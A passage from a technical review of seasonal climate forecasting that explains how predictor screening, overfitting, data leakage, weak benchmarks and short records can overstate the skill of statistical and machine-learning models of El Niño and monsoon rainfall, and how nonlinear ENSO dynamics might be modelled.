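log(training error variance) + (n + p)/(n − p − 2)

With 40 seasons, it would accept the move from three predictors to nine only if the training error fell by at least 37%.

The linear inverse models of the previous section have the same problem. Vimont and colleagues' seasonal version has 16 predictors and 65 cases per calendar month, so its factor would be 1 + 16/48 = 1.33 if they had not averaged over neighbouring months.

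### The cost of searching for predictors

Forecasters usually screen their predictors by calculating the correlation of many candidates with the target and keeping the best. Over 40 years, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard deviation of about 0.16. If 50 candidates are all unrelated to the target, the best will typically have a correlation of about 0.4, and there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test.

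Gilbert Walker, a pioneer of monsoon forecasting, recognized in 1914 that testing more series makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance. If the chance that one accidental correlation stays below some level is c, he wrote, the chance that all m of them do is c to the power m. DelSole (2010) quotes Walker in *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction* and estimates that April maps of seven atmospheric variables contain about 505 independent series. Even if all 505 were unrelated to the forecast target, the best would reach a correlation of about 0.5 with it over 40 years.

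DelSole then tried to predict India's June–September rainfall. A regression on 15 climate indices explained 53% of the variance over 1979–2008, but 15 predictors unrelated to the rainfall would explain 52% on average in a 30-year record. A standard selection rule reduced the 15 indices to one, which measures air pressure patterns around Scandinavia. Its correlation with the rainfall was 0.41 in those 30 years and −0.12 in the 29 years before them.

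In another test, DelSole mapped the correlation between sea surface temperature and monsoon rainfall, once for January–March and once for April–June, and turned each map into a predictor. A regression on the two predictors explained 74% of the rainfall variance over 1950–1989, but its forecasts for the withheld years 1990–2006 correlated at −0.12 with observed rainfall. The regression had only two slopes to estimate, but the rainfall data had also determined the weight of every point on both maps. The usual check, leaving out one year at a time and predicting it from the rest, did not reveal the problem because the maps had been made with data from every year, including the one left out.

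These were all linear regressions, so the danger does not come from nonlinearity itself. Monsoon forecasting has long had the same problem. Stephenson and Rupa Kumar, in *Predicting the Asian Summer Monsoon*, list many published predictors based on Indian temperatures alone, including May minimums in the west, March minimums in the eastern peninsula and May minimums in the west-central region. Each choice of place and month is another chance to find a predictor that fits by luck. In 1991, *A Power Regression Model for Long Range Forecast of Southwest Monsoon Rainfall* argued that forecasts based on one to four predictors could not always be reliable, and proposed 16. The India Meteorological Department used this model for its official forecasts. With 40 years of data, 16 predictors give an error factor of 1.70, even without counting the search for them or the power to which the model raises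 each one. The predictors would have to explain 41% of the rainfall variance just to match the long-term average.

DelSole and Shukla (2002) examined linear regressions for the same rainfall and were among those who found that the 16-predictor model had recently done no better than climatology. According to Sadhuram (2006), in *Long-range forecast of monthly rainfall over India during summer monsoon season*, their main result was that a minimum number of predictors is sufficient.

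Their own work later showed how selection can mislead. The predictor that had seemed most useful was the winter temperature of northern Europe. A *Corrigendum* (2006) disclosed that they had accidentally used the temperature from the winter after each monsoon, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The temperature of the winter before turned out not to be an important predictor. A search picks whatever matches the past best, whether the match comes from a real relation or a mistake in the data.

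Forecasts can also fail because a real relation has weakened, and many researchers blamed changing relations for the failures of the monsoon models. DelSole tested how much screening alone could explain. He generated 200 random series, which had no real relation to the rainfall, and built a regression from the six that best matched it. Its hindcasts for 1981–2004 were about as good as those made with the Indian department's actual predictors from May 2006. He concluded that, after allowing for screening, some operational forecasts had no demonstrable skill. The predictors may still have had some value, but the hindcasts could not show it.

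Flexible models do much of this searching automatically. With ten predictors and 40 years, a regression tree compares up to 390 possible thresholds before making its first split. Many of these are nearly the same test, but the tree still picks the best of a large number of candidates, then repeats the search within each smaller group.

Barnett and Hasselmann (1979) urged climate forecasters to consider skill and statistical significance together when choosing a model. Three decades later, Tippett's *Predictor selection* (2010) still called the choice of predictors an unsolved problem.

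### How to restrain a flexible model

A forecaster can keep a model with many coefficients and limit how far the data can move them, which statisticians call regularisation. Ridge regression, for example, chooses the coefficients b that minimise

Σ(outcome − forecast)² + λΣb²

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, all the coefficients shrink towards zero and the forecast approaches the long-term average.

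For a single predictor with a variance of 1, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient by n/(n + λ). With 40 cases, a noise variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 0.3, the least-squares estimate is right on average and has an expected squared error of 1/40 = 0.025. Multiplying it by 0.78 (λ = 11) makes it too small on average, but it varies less from sample to sample, and the error falls to 0.020. If the true coefficient is only 0.1, the best multiplier is 0.29, which reduces the error from 0.025 to 0.007. Shrinkage helps most when the relation is weak compared with the noise, as it usually is in seasonal forecasting.

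Shrinkage also changes the trade-off in adding squares and products. Suppose, for simplicity, that the nine predictors from the earlier example are uncorrelated. If the forecaster shrinks the six new coefficients to a fifth of their least-squares values, their variance falls to 0.2² = 4% of what it was. The model now captures only a fifth of each real nonlinear effect, but missing 80% of an effect leaves only 0.8² = 64% of the squared bias from omitting it. The forecaster therefore removes 36% of that squared bias while adding only 4% of the variance that the unshrunk coefficients would add.

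A heavily penalised flexible model can therefore be safer than an unpenalised regression. DelSole's regression on 15 indices had no penalty, and its error on new data, according to the formula, is about twice the residual variance. A kernel method would have 30 coefficients for the same 30 years, but with a strong enough penalty its forecasts would stay close to the long-term average. The number of coefficients is a poor guide to the risk of overfitting. Panahi and Bracco's learned correction has more than 150 weights for each month of data, and it still improved on their four-predictor regression.

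Averaging is another way to reduce variance. If the forecasts of B models each have a variance of v and a correlation of c with one another, their average has a variance of

v × (c + (1 − c)/B)

If the errors of any two trees have a correlation of c = 0.3, averaging 500 trees removes about 70% of the variance of a single tree, and adding another 500 removes almost no more. The errors are correlated because all the trees are trained on the same few dozen years. Random forests lower c by resampling the data and, usually, by letting each split consider only some of the predictors. This lets averaging remove more of the variance, but it doesn't let averaging reduce bias.

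Forecasters often limit overfitting in neural networks by early stopping. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and they stop it when the error on some held-back years begins to rise. This works because training usually picks up strong, broad patterns before weak ones. If each step closes 20% of the remaining gap for a strong pattern but only 1% for a weak one, then after ten steps the model has learned 89% of the strong pattern and 10% of the weak one. Stopping there has much the same effect as a ridge penalty that falls mostly on the weak pattern. However, the held-back years can't be used for training, and in a 40-year record they may be too few to show when to stop.

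Physical knowledge can narrow the choice before any fitting. A forecaster might require that more heat content never lowers the El Niño forecast, or fix the form of the equations in advance, as XRO does. DelSole recommends choosing predictors from physics or from dynamical model results, or keeping them all and applying ridge regression. He also suggests limiting the number of predictors in advance to about a tenth of the number of independent cases, or four for a 40-season record. Such constraints help only if they are roughly right, because a wrong one adds a bias that more data cannot remove.

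Forecasters usually estimate the strength of a penalty from the same short record. Oettli, Nonaka and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Dynamical and Statistical Modeling to Improve the Prediction*, used nine machine-learning methods to forecast temperatures around Tokyo two months ahead, with data from 1983 to 2020. The combined system beat both persistence and the dynamical model that supplied its predictors. But Oettli and colleagues warn that the small sample made the statistical model harder to calibrate and its skill harder to judge reliably.

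### How many cases does each method need?

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they predict which patients will die or recover. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) compared methods on simulated data based on three groups of real patients. They copied each group 6 to 20 times to obtain 17,000 to 26,000 artificial patients, then generated new outcomes from five known models in turn, including a logistic regression (the version of linear regression for yes-or-no outcomes), a neural network and a random forest. Each method was therefore tested at least once on outcomes generated by a model of its own type.

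They fitted each method to samples of increasing size and tested it on a separate half of the patients. Their score was the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They called the gap between the score on the fitted data and the score on the separate half "optimism". The table gives the number of events (patients with the outcome) per predictor at which optimism fell below 0.01:

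| Patients | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 55–127 for most true models | 850 when the truth was a forest, otherwise not reached |
| Traumatic brain injury | 18–23 | 163 when the truth was a forest, otherwise not reached |
| Minor head injury | 14–28 for three of the five true models | Not reached |

Neural networks and support vector machines, a kind of kernel method, also needed far more data than logistic regression. Van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that the modern methods may need more than ten times as many events per predictor.

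That conclusion is only partly about forecast accuracy. It is also about optimism, which is how much a model's fit to past data overstates its accuracy on new data. The random forests tended to fit their training cases very closely, so in most of the tests their optimism stayed high even with plenty of data. On the separate patients, however, the forests scored about as well as logistic regression.

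With plenty of data, unnecessary flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly. The full cancer sample had about 860 events per predictor. When a logistic regression had generated the outcomes, the forest scored 0.784 and the logistic regression 0.797. When a forest had generated them, the forest scored 0.929 and the logistic regression 0.880. The simulation favoured the forest here because copies of the same patient appeared in both halves, and a forest can learn to recognise them. But the researchers mostly used default settings, and more careful regularisation might have reduced the amount of data the flexible methods needed.

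A record with 20 El Niño events and four predictors has five events per predictor, below even the rule of thumb of ten that van der Ploeg and colleagues endorse for logistic regression. Forecasting the Niño3.4 index needs less data, since a temperature carries more information than a yes or no. The ranking of the methods is therefore more likely to apply to ENSO than the exact numbers are. The number of years a flexible model would need for ENSO also depends on how strong the nonlinearity is.

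## How can a real improvement be told from luck, leakage or a weak benchmark?

A short record makes it hard to fit a flexible model well and just as hard to show that the model is good. Suppose a neural network's hindcasts of Niño3.4 correlate with the observations at 0.65, and a regression's at 0.55. The network may have learned something real. But the researchers may also have given it information that no forecaster had at the time, tested it on a lucky run of years, or compared it with a poor regression.

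### How the future gets into a hindcast

Leakage is a link between the predictors and the outcome that exists in the test data but would not exist in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields that found such errors, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined four studies of civil war in which complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression. Once they fixed the leaks, the complex models were no longer substantively better. According to their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), three of the studies used data whose gaps had been filled in incorrectly, which let test information into the training data. The fourth used predictors that were close stand-ins for civil war itself.

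Choosing predictors on the full record, as in DelSole's monsoon example, is also leakage. So is random cross-validation of monthly data, in which the researcher shuffles the months into, say, ten groups and forecasts each group with a model fitted to the other nine. About 99% of the held-out months then have at least one neighbouring month in the training data. Neighbouring months start from nearly the same ocean conditions and have nearly the same outcome, so a model that can identify the neighbour can copy its outcome. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.9, copying gives an apparent skill of 0.9 at any lead, even at twelve months, where the real skill may be close to zero. A regression with four coefficients cannot memorise individual months and gains much less, so this test is biased towards the flexible model.

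Researchers can also leak information by using the test years to choose a model. Suppose they try 20 versions of a network on the same 18 years, and each version has a true correlation of 0.5 with the observations. Each score has a standard error of about 0.18, and most of this error is shared because the versions are tested on the same years. Even if the scores have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the best of the 20 will average about 0.61, while a regression with the same true skill, run once, will average about 0.50. For this reason, the checklist for forecast providers in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) includes disclosure of any model selection or fine-tuning on the test data.

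### Filters that look ahead

Smoothing can accidentally leak future data into a model's input. Monthly Niño3.4 is noisy, so researchers often smooth it before training a model. A centred five-month average replaces the June value with the mean of April to August, so a forecast that starts from June uses data from July and August. If the target is the smoothed September value, which averages July to November, two of its five months are already in the input. Even if the monthly values were independent random numbers, these two averages would have a correlation of 0.4.

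More elaborate methods can have the same problem. Some researchers split a series into fast and slow components and forecast each separately. If they split the whole record at once, adding one year at the end changes the components of every earlier year, as *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) points out.

Hassanibesheli, Kurths and Boers (2022), in *Long-term ENSO prediction with echo-state networks*, used a filter to separate the slow part of ENSO from the fast part, and reported useful forecasts up to 21 months ahead. They acknowledged that the filter makes the method hard to use in real time. They also chose the filter's cutoff for its forecast skill, although they found that the choice made only a slight difference.

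Jinno, Mitsui and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term prediction of El Niño-Southern Oscillation using reservoir computing*, built a filter that avoids the problem. Each filtered value is a weighted sum of present and past months only:

filtered value at t = Σ w(k) × N(t − k), for k = 0, 1, …, 65

where N is the monthly Niño3.4 index. The weights w(k) follow a wave that fades as k increases. An automatic search adjusted its shape to make the filtered series follow recurring patterns while staying close to the original. The result keeps mainly the cycles of about four to eight years.

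Jinno and colleagues then trained an echo-state network, the main type of reservoir computing, on the filtered series. They tuned it on forecasts starting in 1986–1995 and tested it on 180 forecasts starting in 2001–2015, each time training on the previous 100 years. The correlation stayed above 0.5 for 29 months. Because the filter delays the series by about five months, they counted this as 24 months.

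This design keeps future values out of the inputs and separates the network's tuning years from its test years, but it does not show that anyone can forecast El Niño itself two years ahead. The target was the filtered series, and a filtered value 24 months ahead is calculated partly from months that are already over when the forecast begins. Jinno and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not directly comparable with earlier ones, and that the network did relatively poorly on the record El Niño of 2015–16. They did not report a linear regression on the same filtered values, which would be a natural benchmark because a smooth oscillation is fairly easy to extrapolate.

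### Counting wins against a regression

Even a hindcast without leaks can overstate a model's skill if the benchmark is weak, as persistence was for the 1997–98 El Niño. Weak benchmarks are also a problem well outside climate research. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) report that they regularly find inadequate benchmarks in papers from top AI conferences and journals, including some that won best-paper awards.

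A better benchmark can still be very simple. DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, used a regression with one predictor:

forecast = a + b × (latest monthly Niño3.4)

They fitted a separate a and b for each calendar month and lead time, then compared the resulting forecasts with those of the dynamical models in a North American archive.

They did not compare correlations or average errors, because the usual significance tests for these assume that the two sets of scores are independent. In practice, two models often fail on the same event. DelSole and Tippett instead asked which forecast was closer to the observed value each time. The model under test takes a step up when it wins and a step down when it loses, so its position after N forecasts is its wins minus its losses. If the two are equally good and the comparisons are independent, this is a random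 walk, like the running total of a series of coin tosses. In 95% of cases it will end within about

±1.96√N

of zero. For example, a model that wins 62 of 100 comparisons ends at +24, outside the range of ±19.6, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The test requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors, and a plot of the walk also shows when one model started to do better. One American model's walk changed slope around 2000, probably because its developers had started using new satellite data in late 1998. However, the test doesn't account for the size of each win, so a model that misses every large El Niño could still be rated better if it wins most months by a few hundredths of a degree.

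DelSole and Tippett fitted the regression to 1982–1998 and tested it on 1999–2014. At a lead of two and a half months, the regression was significantly better than the average of the dynamical models and than all but two of the individual models. A separate test on 2011–2014 used more recent data to refit the regression and correct the dynamical models. In that test, the regression was about as good as all but one of the dynamical models.

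However, successive months are not independent. A model that is better in March will probably be better in April too, so the walk can drift outside the range more than 5% of the time even when neither model is better in the long run. DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections, but the errors were still correlated after 12 months, so they applied the test unchanged. They argue that a run of wins is still useful because it suggests giving that model more weight next time. A run of wins is a good reason to favour the model next month, but much weaker evidence that it is better in the long run.

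### Fair and unfair corrections

The dynamical models' results also depend heavily on how researchers correct their biases. A dynamical model starts close to the observed ocean and then drifts towards its own average climate, which may be a degree too warm or too cold. Forecasters therefore subtract the model's average forecast for that calendar month and lead. This average can leak future data if it includes years after the forecast was made.

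Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, tested this with nine dynamical models. They used 1982–1998 as the training period and 1999–2016 as the test period, and compared several corrections:

| Method | Average subtracted from each forecast |
|---|---|
| Biased | Observed temperatures in 1982–1998 |
| Fair | The model's forecasts in 1982–1998 |
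| Fair, sliding | The model's forecasts in a window just before the current one |
| Fair, growing | All the model's earlier forecasts |
| Unfair | The model's forecasts in the test period |
| Unfair, cross-validated | The same, leaving out a few years around the current forecast |

Suppose a model's six-month forecasts for December averaged 27.0°C in the training period and 28.0°C in the test period, and it now forecasts 28.5°C. The fair anomaly, measured from the training average, is +1.5°C, a strong El Niño. The unfair anomaly, measured from the test average, is +0.5°C. If the ocean itself hasn't warmed, the unfair anomaly is the better forecast, but nobody could have calculated it until the test period was over.

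Risbey and colleagues used the random-walk test to compare each model with the same kind of one-predictor regression that DelSole and Tippett had used, at leads of 1 to 11 months. At three months, the dynamical models were about as good as the regression or somewhat worse under four of the five methods in the main comparison. Under the unfair method, the weaker models caught up, and no model was clearly different from the regression. ECMWF's SEAS5 was the best dynamical model at short leads, but by six months it too was indistinguishable from the regression.

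At six months, almost every model did better with the unfair correction than with the fair one, and for one group the unfair version won about 80% of the comparisons. The tropical Pacific had cooled slightly between the two periods, while the models' longer forecasts had become warmer. Only the unfair correction removed the resulting error, which reached 1.5°C for some months and leads. Leaving out up to seven years around each forecast made almost no difference, because the remaining test years had much the same bias. Risbey and colleagues therefore reject the WMO guidance that cross-validated correction is best practice.

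Two models ranked among the best under the unfair method and among the worst under the fair one, which weakens the defence that the unfair method treats every model alike. A better defence is that hindcasts are few, so using them all gives a steadier estimate of the bias. Risbey and colleagues accept that the unfair method can show how good the models would be without their biases, which is useful to know but is not the accuracy a farmer would get from a real forecast.

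The choice of years mattered even more when Risbey and colleagues looked only at the onset of El Niño, with about half a dozen forecasts at each lead. The dynamical models beat the regression at every lead, but when the training and test periods were swapped, they did only about as well as the regression. For La Niña the pattern was the opposite. The models' biases became warmer from the training period to the test period in one order and colder in the other, and a forecast that drifts warm will seem to predict El Niño.

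Statistical models can have a similar problem. If a researcher measures anomalies against a 1991–2020 average and tests forecasts for 2005–2020, the average includes data from the test years. So does a trend line fitted to the whole record. The effect is small if the climate is steady and larger if it has shifted.

### What can 18 years show?

Risbey and colleagues' test period has 18 years, or 216 monthly forecasts at each lead. If all 216 were independent, a model would need to win 123 of them, or 57%, for a significant difference at the 5% level. If the forecasts within each year were repeats of one another, there would be only 18 independent cases, and the model would need to win 14, or 78%. (The probability of 13 or more wins by chance is 4.8%, but a two-sided test also counts 13 or more losses, which doubles this to 9.6%. For 14, the doubled figure is 3.1%.) The actual threshold lies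 between 57% and 78%.

The chance of detecting a real improvement is called the power of a test. If a model truly wins a share p of independent comparisons, the number needed for 80% power at the 5% level is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.6 this gives (1.39/0.1)², or about 190. The table compares three true win rates:

| True win rate | Chance of a significant result in 18 years | Forecasts needed for 80% power |
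|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | about 190 |
| 70% | 33% | about 50 |
| 80% | 72% | about 20 |

A 60% win rate corresponds to a squared error about a third lower if the two models' errors are normally distributed, average zero and have a correlation of 0.8. With one independent case a year, an 18-year test would miss such an improvement nine times out of ten. Failing to find a significant gain in a test this short is therefore weak evidence that no gain exists. Small tests also exaggerate the gains they do find, because a model with a true win rate of 60% would have to win in at least 78% of the 18 years to pass.

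Tests that use the size of the errors can be more powerful, but they do not remove the problem. Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, compared summer temperature forecasts from one dynamical model, started with and without realistic soil and snow conditions. Over 17 summers, the realistic conditions raised the correlation for central Europe from 0.56 to 0.80. The gain was not quite significant (p = 0.057), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.65. If the true gain were as large as the measured one, the test would detect it only half the time. Siegert and colleagues recommend about 40 years of hindcasts. For winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern over the North Atlantic, they estimate that detecting a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 would take 120 years of hindcasts.

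A small gain is easier to detect when the two forecasts are very similar, because most of the luck then affects both equally. In another comparison by Siegert and colleagues, a finer grid raised the correlation of ENSO forecasts with observations from 0.78 to 0.85. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.97 with each other. A test that allowed for this similarity gave p = 0.019, while the common test that ignores it gave p = 0.29. A flexible model that makes small corrections to a regression may therefore be easier to evaluate than one built separately.

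### A sound comparison

The safest hindcast repeats what a forecaster could have done at the time. To forecast 1990, the researcher uses only data available before the forecast date. They choose the model's settings by forecasting, say, each year from 1975 to 1989 from the years before it. They then fix the settings, fit the model to all the available data, forecast 1990, and repeat the procedure for 1991. This is called nested time-ordered validation, because the tuning happens inside each training period. At each step, the researcher must also redo everything else that uses data, including the long-term averages, trends, filters and choice of predictors.

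The training data for a forecast made on 1 January 1990 cannot include a six-month forecast made the previous October, because its outcome is not yet known.

Under this procedure, a flexible model's average score may understate how good it is now, because its earlier forecasts used less training data. If the record starts in 1950, the model that forecasts 1990 has only 40 years to train on, while one built today would have more than 75. Holding out blocks of several years, with a gap on each side, gives every forecast a longer training record but lets the model train on later years. Reporting both results would show how much the choice matters.

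The nonlinear model and the linear benchmark should have the same predictors and the same amount of tuning. Jinno and colleagues tried up to 1,000 combinations of settings for their network, so a regression should get a similar search over ridge penalties, seasonal terms and perhaps a few squared terms. Both models should also be trained to minimise the same measure of error. Hewamalage and colleagues describe comparisons that scored every model on absolute error but trained only the new one to minimise it, while the others minimised squared error. If a network's results depend on its random starting weights, the researcher should report the average over many starts or choose one using only the tuning years.

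Choosing the main lead time and score before seeing any results also helps, because 12 lead times and 12 target months give a model 144 chances to win by luck.

The most reliable check is to publish forecasts before the outcome is known, because hindcasts can use data that weren't available at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) describes an AI system whose hindcasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions had an average error 11% lower than that of the main US benchmark, a combination of many teams' forecasts. But the system had used figures that health agencies had since corrected, while the teams had only the uncorrected ones. The system's error was 31% lower where the latest figure had changed by more than a quarter, but its advantage disappeared where the change was no more than 1%. Although the hindcasts were misleading, the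 approach still worked well the next season, when a revised version of the system made its forecasts in real time and came first for all three diseases in the comparison.

ENSO forecasters can make the same kind of comparison using the University of Hawaii Sea Level Center's *El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO) research forecast*, which publishes real-time Niño3.4 forecasts up to 12 months ahead from a seasonal linear inverse model, a strong linear benchmark. Such records grow slowly, so a few years of real-time forecasts cannot show which of two good models is slightly better. But they can reveal serious leakage fairly quickly, because a model that seemed almost perfect in hindcasts will start to make large errors.

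## Is there nonlinear structure to learn, and how many years of data does it take?

A flexible model can beat a good linear one only if the system contains a nonlinear pattern that repeats from event to event. The physics of the tropical Pacific is nonlinear, but much of that nonlinearity disappears in monthly averages, and some of what remains can't be forecast.

### Why monthly averages look nearly linear

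Bursts of westerly wind push warm water east and can help to start an El Niño. Suppose a burst occurs on any day when the wind exceeds a threshold, which is a strongly nonlinear rule. Suppose also that daily winds have a standard deviation of 1, that the threshold is 1 above the usual average, and that each degree of ocean warming raises the average wind by 0.2. The share of days with a burst is then:

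| Temperature anomaly | −2°C | −1°C | 0°C | +1°C | +2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a burst | 8% | 12% | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| Straight line between the end values | 8% | 13% | 18% | 23% | 27% |

The monthly relation is nearly linear even though the daily rule is all-or-nothing. The timing of each burst is still random. Because the ocean responds over months, it adds up many short, nearly independent pushes, and their sum behaves like random noise. *A Hybrid Deep-Learning Model for El Niño Southern Oscillation* (Schloer, Newman and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason a linear inverse model (LIM) may suit a slow ocean coupled to a much faster atmosphere.

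Forecast results fit this view. *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021) cites a 2017 comparison by Newman and Sardeshmukh, in which a LIM forecast tropical sea temperatures about as well as a group of North American dynamical models. According to *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), slow and largely linear patterns also keep LIMs competitive with far more flexible models in forecasts from weeks to a season ahead. However, similar skill doesn't prove that nothing nonlinear is left to predict, because both kinds of model could be missing the same signal.

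### El Niño and La Niña are not mirror images

If a LIM forecasts +1.2°C from some map of anomalies, it forecasts −1.2°C from the same map with every sign reversed. Real warm and cold events are less symmetric. Han, Fedorov and Vialard (2025), in *Realistic ENSO Dynamics Requires a Damped Nonlinear Recharge Oscillator*, averaged the moderate and strong events of 1970–2024 in the Niño3 region of the eastern Pacific:

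| | El Niño | La Niña |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak | +1.9°C | −1.3°C |
| Time from the peak until the event ends | 7.0 months | 14.1 months |

Of the La Niñas, 56% continued into a second year, but none of the El Niños was followed by another El Niño one or two years later. Both figures come from very few events. The asymmetry also varies between periods. Skewness, which is positive when large warm anomalies are more common than equally large cold ones, ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 in 50-year periods since 1870, and recent decades are near the top of that range.

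### Can a forecaster use the asymmetry?

The asymmetry could come from noise that depends on the state of the ocean. In the wind example, if the days are independent, the number of burst days in a month has a standard deviation of 1.5 when the ocean is 2°C colder than average and 2.4 when it is 2°C warmer. A warm ocean therefore gets larger random pushes, which turn some El Niños into very strong ones. The record will then be asymmetric, but no model can predict which El Niño will get the extra push, so a forecaster can only give warm forecasts a wider range of uncertainty.

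Slow nonlinear dynamics can produce a similar asymmetry. For example, when the eastern Pacific becomes warm enough for deep storm clouds to form, the winds may weaken further and add to the warming. The same starting conditions would then tend to have the same effect, so a model could learn the relationship.

Jiang, Andreou and Chen (2026), in *Causal Fingerprints Reveal Hidden Mechanisms in Partially-Observed Dynamical Systems*, built a small ENSO model of each type. With T for surface temperature and h for heat content, the temperature equations are:

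Nonlinear feedback: dT/dt = c + RT + Fh + b₂T² + b₃T³ + noise

State-dependent noise: dT/dt = RT + Fh + (1 + B × max(T, 0)) × noise

They tuned both to the mean, variance and persistence of Niño3 temperatures since 1980. The fit was almost equally good, with variances of 0.894 and 0.891 against an observed 0.898. But the two models imply very different forecasts. The table uses their published coefficients to work out how fast the temperature should change, on average, when heat content is normal:

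| Anomaly now | Nonlinear feedback | State-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| +2°C | +0.9°C per year | −1.5°C per year |
| +1°C | −0.7°C per year | −0.7°C per year |
| −1°C | +1.3°C per year | +0.7°C per year |
| −2°C | +7.0°C per year | +1.5°C per year |

These are only initial rates, and heat content is rarely normal during a strong event. Still, if the nonlinear-feedback model were right, a flexible model could greatly improve forecasts from extreme conditions, whereas under the noise model a linear forecast of the average outcome would be the best possible. The two models agree at +1°C, where data are plentiful, and differ most in extreme conditions, where there are few data to test them.

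Jiang and colleagues propose distinguishing such models by how much later temperatures change the estimate of earlier heat content. In their simulations, this measure sometimes gave clearly different patterns for the two models, but it has not yet shown which one describes the real Pacific better.

The two mechanisms could also operate together. In the experiments of *Supplementary Material for “Climatology and natural and forced changes of ENSO variability”*, the skewness from a squared temperature term and from state-dependent noise added up. The paper also warns that least squares can fail badly when the noise depends on the state, so fitting a curve to the record may not separate the two mechanisms.

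### How strong is the predictable part?

Han and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of each mechanism using the recharge oscillator, a standard two-variable model of ENSO. If T and h are each measured in standard deviations and time in months, their version is

dT/dt = RT + F₁h + b₁T² − cT³ + σ₁(1 + B × max(T, 0)) × noise

dh/dt = −εh − F₂T − b₂T² + σ₂ × noise

where R varies with the season and h is the heat content of the western Pacific. The terms with F₁ and F₂ produce the basic cycle between heat content and surface temperature. B sets how much the noise grows in warm conditions, and b₁, b₂ and c set the strength of the predictable nonlinear terms.

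They first turned on the nonlinear terms one at a time, in a simpler version without seasons:

- State-dependent noise made El Niños about 0.5°C stronger and two months shorter, but barely changed how long La Niñas lasted.
- The squared term in the temperature equation shortened El Niños and lengthened La Niñas.
- The squared term in the heat equation made La Niñas stronger than El Niños, which is the wrong way round. But no other term could explain why heat content falls so far below normal after some El Niños.

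Han and colleagues then tried many combinations of coefficients. They simulated 30,000 years for each one, cut the result into 50-year pieces, and counted how many pieces resembled the observed record in their variability, skewness, extremes, persistence and seasonal cycle. The best combination had state-dependent noise and fairly weak predictable nonlinearity. It was also so strongly damped that, without noise, anomalies would die away over about 20 months, much less than the roughly four-year length of a typical ENSO cycle. Its El Niños lasted 9.3 months on average and its La Niñas 12.2, a smaller difference than in the observations.

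These coefficients can be used to roughly compare signal and noise. Suppose a strong El Niño keeps T at two standard deviations for three months. The squared temperature term adds 3 × 0.02 × 2² = 0.24 standard deviations to T, while the noise typically adds or removes 0.62. In the heat equation, the squared term removes 3 × 0.03 × 2² = 0.36 standard deviations of heat, about the same as the typical noise of 0.35. By this estimate, noise mostly determines the final strength of a large El Niño, but the extra heat loss that follows is partly predictable. A nonlinear model might therefore help more with predicting the La Niña after a strong El Niño than with predicting the El Niño's peak.

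Other researchers doubt that ENSO is damped. *An improved noise model for representing westerly wind bursts* (2025) reports that fitting too simple a recharge oscillator can make ENSO look damped even when it is self-sustaining, meaning it would continue without noise. Han and colleagues avoided the usual regression fit partly because of this problem. Self-sustaining versions of their model produced too few extremes. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extremes are, averaged 2.2 or less in those versions, compared with 2.8–4.8 in the observations and 3 for a normal distribution. This is good evidence for damping, although it depends on the equations they chose. They also matched the model to ENSO's general behaviour and did not test its forecasts.

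### A linear model on a stretched scale

A model can include asymmetry without estimating many new coefficients. *A Low-Order Data-Driven Model of ENSO Diversity* (Martinez-Villalobos, Capotondi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a non-Gaussian LIM. An ordinary LIM produces Gaussian anomalies, so warm and cold extremes are equally likely. The observed extremes also differ in location, with the strongest El Niños in the eastern Pacific and the strongest La Niñas in the central Pacific.

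The method describes the ocean by ten temperature variables, including one index for the eastern Pacific and one for the central Pacific. It transforms each variable y to make its distribution roughly normal:

((y + 1)^λ − 1)/λ if y is zero or more

−((1 − y)^(2−λ) − 1)/(2 − λ) if y is negative

With λ = 1 nothing changes, while a smaller λ compresses large positive values. The researchers estimated λ separately for each variable, fitted an ordinary LIM to the transformed variables, and converted its output back to the original scale. For the eastern Pacific index λ is 0.45, which gives:

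| Transformed value | Original value |
|---|---|
| +2 | +3.2 |
| +1 | +1.3 |
| −1 | −0.8 |
| −2 | −1.5 |

If the linear model halves an anomaly over some months, +2 becomes +1 and −2 becomes −1 on the transformed scale. On the original scale, the warm event falls from 3.2 to 1.3, losing about 60% of its strength, while the cold event goes from −1.5 to −0.8, losing only about 45%. A single number for this variable therefore makes warm events stronger and shorter-lived than cold ones, whereas adding every square and product of the ten variables to a LIM would require 550 new coefficients.

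Martinez-Villalobos and colleagues simulated 10,000 years with their model and compared 75-year segments with the record for 1948–2022. One measure of asymmetry was the curvature in the relation between the two main temperature patterns. It was −0.30 in the observations and between −0.33 and −0.16 in 90% of the simulated segments, whereas it averages zero in an ordinary linear inverse model (LIM). Their model also reproduced the faster growth and decay of El Niño.

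They have not yet tested whether the new model forecasts better. They describe it as a practical way around the debate over noise and dynamics, but that debate matters for forecasting because the model builds the asymmetry between warm and cold events into the expected path of each event. If the asymmetry comes mainly from state-dependent noise, the model could look very realistic and still predict differences that do not occur on average.

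### Teaching a network to correct a linear model

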